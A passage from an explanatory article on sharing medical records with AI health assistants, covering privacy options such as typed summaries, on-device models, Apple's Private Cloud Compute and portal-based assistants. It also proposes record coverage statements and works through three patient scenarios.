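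Under this guidance, charting Ruth's LDL results or explaining what LDL means would probably not require FDA review. A feature that told her to double her statin dose, or claimed to detect a heart rhythm disorder from her watch data, would be much closer to a medical device. Apple had to get FDA authorisation before its watch could alert people to signs of such a disorder. The guidance is hard to apply to ChatGPT because it can do all of these things in one conversation, depending on what Ruth asks.

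The EU has stricter rules for software whose maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment. Such software usually needs approval from an independent body before it goes on sale, so an assistant intended for this use would have to comply with medical device rules as well as the GDPR.

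## Ways to keep the benefit with less exposure

US law gives patients limited control over a record once it reaches an AI company, so it matters how much of the record they send and where it goes. Data minimisation means collecting and using no more data than a task needs. To explain a rise in cholesterol, for example, an assistant might need two test results and a list of medicines, but not ten years of clinicians' notes. Patients can share less, and developers can build assistants that read or keep less.

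| Option | How it works | What it protects against | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed summary | User types the relevant conditions, medicines and results | Notes and unrelated history reaching the AI company | Effort, and facts the user forgets | Summaries did about as well as full records in the Google study, but a model wrote them |
| One document | User shares a single result or letter | The rest of the record leaving the provider | Missing history | Very little research |
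| Approval for each use | Assistant asks before reading connected data | Diagnoses entering unrelated chats | Repeated prompts | ChatGPT's default in July, but now only an option |
| Separate health space | Health chats and memories stay apart from others | Health facts resurfacing elsewhere | User has to remember to go there | Most early users' health chats took place outside it |
| Fetching only relevant parts | Software selects, for example, lab results but not notes | Disclosure of facts the question didn't need | It may miss a note that changes the answer | Plausible, but the Google study didn't test it |
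| Processing on the user's device | A model runs on the phone or laptop | Copies at an AI company | Smaller models | Promising for narrow tasks |
| Sealed cloud hardware | Server can't keep or reveal the request | Misuse by the company's staff, and stored copies | Few products | Outsiders can inspect Apple's system, but it isn't a medical assistant |
| Assistant run by the provider | Assistant works inside the patient portal | The record leaving HIPAA's protection | It may see only one provider's chart | Mostly the companies' own claims |

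### Typing a summary or sharing one document

In the Google study, clinicians found that answers based on a short summary were about as helpful as those based on the full record. Many patients could therefore start by typing a summary. Ruth might write: "I'm 52 and have no heart disease or diabetes. My LDL was 141 last year and is 162 now. I stopped taking a statin in between. What should I ask my doctor?"

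This includes the most likely explanation, the statin, and leaves out her depression. But some antidepressants, such as mirtazapine, can raise cholesterol, so hers could also matter. She can ask which common medicines raise LDL and check the list herself, without telling the assistant what she takes.

People who take many medicines can copy the list from their patient portal rather than rely on memory, delete anything they no longer take, and save the text to reuse.

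For questions about a particular appointment, the clinician's note may be more useful. *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)*, a guide from OpenNotes, a research programme on patients' access to their notes, gives steps suggested by experts at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The patient removes identifying details from the note, copies it into the AI tool and adds their current concerns. They then ask for a summary and for three questions to take to their next visit.

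Notes often contain old problems and details included only because of insurance rules, so copying just the relevant paragraphs exposes less than uploading the whole letter.

Removing a name and address keeps the details most useful for identity theft out of the chat if it leaks, but the text still isn't anonymous to OpenAI, because the user is logged in to an account. OpenNotes acknowledges that very few studies have looked at using AI to understand notes. One early test found that people got more accurate information when they asked the AI to respond as a doctor would.

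### Limiting what a connected assistant reads

A ChatGPT user who has connected a record can choose "Always ask" in the health settings. When Ruth searches for a restaurant, ChatGPT must then ask before using her record, and she can refuse. But the prompt OpenAI showed in July offered access either once or always, so she apparently couldn't allow access to her food allergies and withhold her diagnoses. The setting also doesn't protect her from a breach, because OpenAI keeps the synced copy whether or not ChatGPT reads it.

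January's separate health space had stricter rules for other apps too. Even apps the user had already connected to ChatGPT needed new permission to use health data, and OpenAI required apps to collect only the data they needed.

Users can recreate part of that separation by making a project for health questions and selecting project-only memory. This keeps the project's memories inside it, but ChatGPT can still use the connected record in any chat. To separate the record too, users could also choose the "Always ask" setting, or upload a few documents to the project instead of connecting their records.

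Claude's connection to HealthEx limits access by fetching parts of the record as needed. If Ruth asks about her cholesterol and Claude never opens her psychiatric notes, it can't put anything from them into an email. But HealthEx still holds the whole assembled record, so selective fetching does little to reduce the harm from a breach there.

### Keeping the record on a phone or laptop

If a model runs on the patient's device, no AI company needs to receive the record. iPhone users can download records from supported providers into Apple's Health app. According to Apple's *Health Records & Privacy*, the downloaded records may not be a complete history, and removing a provider's account deletes that provider's records from the user's devices.

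In September, Apple (2026) announced a redesigned Health app, due by the end of the year, with AI-generated insights that can draw on clinical records. The app's movement tests will run entirely on the device. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign* reports that the iPhone will also analyse results from blood tests bought through the app. Apple hasn't specified whether the phone alone will generate the insights based on clinical records, and some of its other AI features use servers. The app also can't yet replace asking ChatGPT a question. CMS's *Apple* lists the company among those that have pledged to offer patients conversational AI, but the features were still under development in July.

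Other people could use a general-purpose model offline. Tom's Guide's *Forget uploading your medical records to ChatGPT* presents a new Google AI that can run offline as an alternative to uploading records. Ruth could turn off her laptop's Wi-Fi, paste in a clinic letter and ask for a plain-language version.

Models that fit on a laptop are usually weaker than the largest ones, which matters more for a difficult diagnosis than for explaining a letter. They can do well on narrow tasks, though. In the small sleep study described earlier, physicians found that a much smaller model stated the participants' data more accurately than GPT Health did.

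### How outsiders can check that a server keeps nothing

A cloud server has to decrypt a question to answer it, so encryption alone can't stop the company from saving a copy. Users normally have to trust the company's promise not to. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, introduced in 2024 for requests too complex for a phone, that lets outsiders check such a promise:

1. **Apple publishes the software.** It adds a digital fingerprint of each version to a public log and releases the version itself for inspection. Apple can't remove an entry from the log without outsiders noticing.
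2. **Researchers examine it.** They can look for code that would save a request or send it elsewhere, run a test copy on a Mac, and confirm that its fingerprint matches the log.
3. **The server identifies its software.** Security hardware in the server measures the software it is running and provides a signed fingerprint.
4. **The user's phone checks the fingerprint.** If it doesn't match an entry in the public log, the phone sends nothing.
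5. **The phone encrypts the request.** Only servers that passed the check can decrypt it. Another company relays the request to hide the user's internet address.
6. **The server answers and deletes the request.** It also changes its disk's encryption key at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

Researchers verify that Apple's published software doesn't keep requests, and the phone verifies that the server is running that software, but nobody outside Apple directly observes the data being deleted.

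Some trust is still necessary. Apple may take up to 90 days to release a software version after logging it, so phones could send data to software that researchers haven't examined yet. Researchers could also miss a flaw, or the hardware could have one. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) considered the design far better than many others, but pointed out that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it didn't train models on the requests, because a trained model retains information from its training data.

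Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public ledger of the hardware there and, for the most sensitive components, checks that rely on at least two independent vendors. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a preview this summer.

No large assistant with connected records appears to work this way yet. OpenAI adds extra encryption to connected data, but it stores a synced copy and the user's chats. If the server kept nothing, the user's device would have to store both. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a healthcare assistant that uses sealed hardware, but describes it as a demonstration that isn't suitable for clinical use. ConfideAI, a small vendor, says it processes clinical text in such hardware, but the only evidence is its own account.

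Sealed hardware protects the data only while the server is processing it. It doesn't stop an agent from then emailing Ruth's diagnosis to her manager.

### Assistants inside the patient portal

Some providers now offer their own assistant, so patients don't have to send their records to a separate consumer company. Epic, which makes record software for hospitals, has built one called Emmie into its MyChart portal. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) describes patients asking questions and getting answers based on their charts. Sutter Health's *Emmie* explains that the assistant can find and summarise notes, results, past visits and messages. It can't diagnose, schedule appointments or message the care team.

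Amazon offers members of its One Medical clinics an assistant that can also book appointments and manage medicines. Members don't need to upload their records, and the company doesn't automatically add conversations to those records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon One Medical releases agentic health AI assistant for members*.

If Ruth's practice offered such an assistant, she could ask about her LDL in the portal where she already sees the result. HIPAA would cover the practice and any AI company working as its contractor, and she wouldn't need an aggregator. Her data could still leak, since hackers have often stolen records from providers' contractors, but fewer new copies of it would exist.

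However, the assistant might have no information about a specialist outside the practice, and it may favour the provider that runs it. The Health Care Blog (2025) compares such tools to Netflix, which recommends films but never tells viewers that a better one is on Hulu. An assistant run by a hospital could explain a proposed operation well but not mention that a rival hospital has more experience with it.

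In TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, Epic says that basing answers on the patient's chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety. This fits the Google study's finding on helpfulness, but Epic's claim doesn't compare its assistant with ChatGPT using the same records. Epic also argues, according to MedCity News, that ChatGPT users have to gather their own information, but this is less true now that ChatGPT can sync records. Epic's stronger argument is that its assistant can prompt patients to take the next step in their care, such as after a procedure.

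OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare is for hospital staff, not patients. Since September, hospitals have been able to connect it to their Epic records. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that the hospital must activate the link and each user must sign in to Epic. UCSF Health in San Francisco, a pilot partner, is still testing the feature in practice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*.

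### Answers that state which records they used

Sharing less can make an answer worse without the patient noticing. In *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, Austria (2026) draws on experience as an emergency and critical care nurse to propose a "record coverage statement" for every answer based on connected records. It would list the health systems and dates the assistant searched and the categories the patient excluded. For Ruth it might read: "This answer used lab results from your family practice, January 2025 to November 2026. It did not use your medicines or clinical notes. Records from other providers may be missing."

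Such a statement could have exposed a mistake in the Google study. A patient asked for instructions after a skin biopsy, and Gemini based its answer on a biopsy from three years earlier, although the record showed later appointments. Sayres and colleagues report that clinicians thought the question was probably about a newer biopsy. If the answer had included the older biopsy's date, the patient could have seen the mistake immediately. The statement could also have shown the woman who asked about her mammogram that the summary contained no results.

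The software should build the statement from a log of what it fetched, because the language model could invent the coverage as easily as it invented the mammogram results. Even an accurate log would show only which records the model received, not whether it used them all.

According to Austria, ChatGPT doesn't show consumers which records shaped an answer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI's healthcare edition for professionals does direct users to the supporting information in the chart.

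Coverage statements could themselves reveal private information. If one said that the patient had excluded addiction records, anyone reading over their shoulder would learn that such records might exist. "You have excluded some records" would be safer but less useful to a doctor. Patients may also stop reading a notice that appears under every answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether these statements help people catch errors. A trial could do so by putting an outdated result in a fictional record.

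Austria nevertheless makes a good case that patients need to know about gaps. US rules have required strict consent for sharing addiction treatment records since the 1970s. In a 2016 Oregon study that Austria cites, some of the 76 people interviewed described those rules as a barrier to coordinating care. An assistant with the same gaps should at least tell the patient about them.

### Whether connecting is safer than pasting

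When ChatGPT Health launched, Axios observed that it formalised the way many people were already sharing test results with chatbots. KFF's survey later found that this habit was common among people who ask AI about their health. One could therefore argue that an official connection reduces harm, because OpenAI doesn't train on synced records but may train on a letter pasted into a chat.

The argument holds only if people stop pasting their records once they connect them. OpenAI says the connection can reduce the need for repeated uploads, but it has published no figures on whether it does. Old uploads would also remain until the user deleted them.

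The connection would also have to avoid exposing much more than people used to paste. Suppose someone pastes ten documents a year, and connecting their records would sync 200. For the expected number of leaked documents to fall, each synced document would have to be less than one-twentieth as likely to leak as a pasted one. This calculation treats all documents as equally sensitive, but a record may contain psychiatric notes that the person would never have pasted.

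If an easy connection persuades many people who wouldn't have uploaded anything to share a full record, total exposure could rise, even if everyone who switched from uploading became safer. The protections would also have to last, and OpenAI has already withdrawn its promise not to train on conversations that use connected records.

The argument for connecting a medical record is strongest for people who regularly upload large parts of it. They could gain protection by connecting the record, deleting the old uploads and turning off model training. Someone who pastes in one blood test a year has little reason to connect, since they could just delete the chat afterwards.

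### What clinicians advise people to share

Jordan Dale, a physician who leads health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, has seen patients get a different diagnosis from AI after leaving out some of their medicines. Dale recommends giving an assistant the full context, but thinking twice about sharing medical records with tools not covered by HIPAA (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*).

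These two pieces of advice are compatible, because patients can often type in the missing facts themselves. Dale's other example is whether a certain movement relieves the pain, which a record might not contain anyway. OpenNotes similarly suggests explaining why one is asking and describing today's symptoms, while removing Social Security and medical record numbers, phone numbers and home addresses. *Health data privacy with AI starts before you press send* (Neely, 2026), on the physicians' site KevinMD, advises people to find out where their information will go, and whether HIPAA protects it there, before sharing anything.

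Dale also asks patients to show him the conversation, so he can see what they told the AI as well as its conclusions. Many patients are reluctant to share this. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites a 2026 Zocdoc survey in which 39% of patients feared their doctor would judge them for using AI, although 77% of doctors felt positively about patients using it. Douglas Spotts, a family doctor in Pennsylvania, makes it easier for patients to share by asking what they have seen online or heard from AI.

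### Three patients, three choices

Ruth has one question about one cholesterol result, so she has little reason to connect her records. She can type in both figures and mention the statin, or use her practice's own assistant if it has one. Her doctor may also send an explanation with the result, in which case she may not need to ask an assistant. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, an Epic tool drafts a plain-language note about a test result, and the clinician can check and edit it.

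Marcus has heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease, and sees specialists at three hospital groups. A saved summary would be enough for many of his questions. If he asked whether he could take ibuprofen for a sore knee, an assistant that knew only his diagnoses should warn him, because ibuprofen can worsen both heart failure and kidney disease. But he also wants to know how his kidney results have changed and why a doctor altered his diuretic in the spring. Answering these questions requires dated results and notes from several places, and a single hospital's assistant may not have them all.

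Marcus therefore has the best case for connecting his records. He should first check the medicine list with his pharmacist, then choose "Always ask" and turn off model training before his first conversation. If he later moves most of his care to one hospital group, that group's own assistant might give him nearly the same help with fewer copies of his records.

Patients can keep a sensitive detail from an assistant and still tell the clinician who needs it. For example, Elena is in a custody dispute and takes naltrexone after treatment for addiction. She needs a tooth removed and wants to know about pain relief. Naltrexone blocks opioid painkillers, so hiding it from her dentist, unlike hiding it from an assistant, could leave her in severe pain.

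EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) repeats a warning that data shared with ChatGPT may be easier to subpoena than a provider's records. The difference may be smaller than the warning suggests, because a court can order a hospital to release records too. But Elena's conversations could contain fears and guesses that aren't in her record, and a portal assistant might also store those.

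She would be safest not connecting her records and phoning the dentist or a pharmacist instead. If she does use an assistant, she could ask how naltrexone affects dental pain relief without saying that she takes it, or use an offline model on a device that only she can unlock. A temporary chat would leave less in her account, but a court order could still require the company to keep it.
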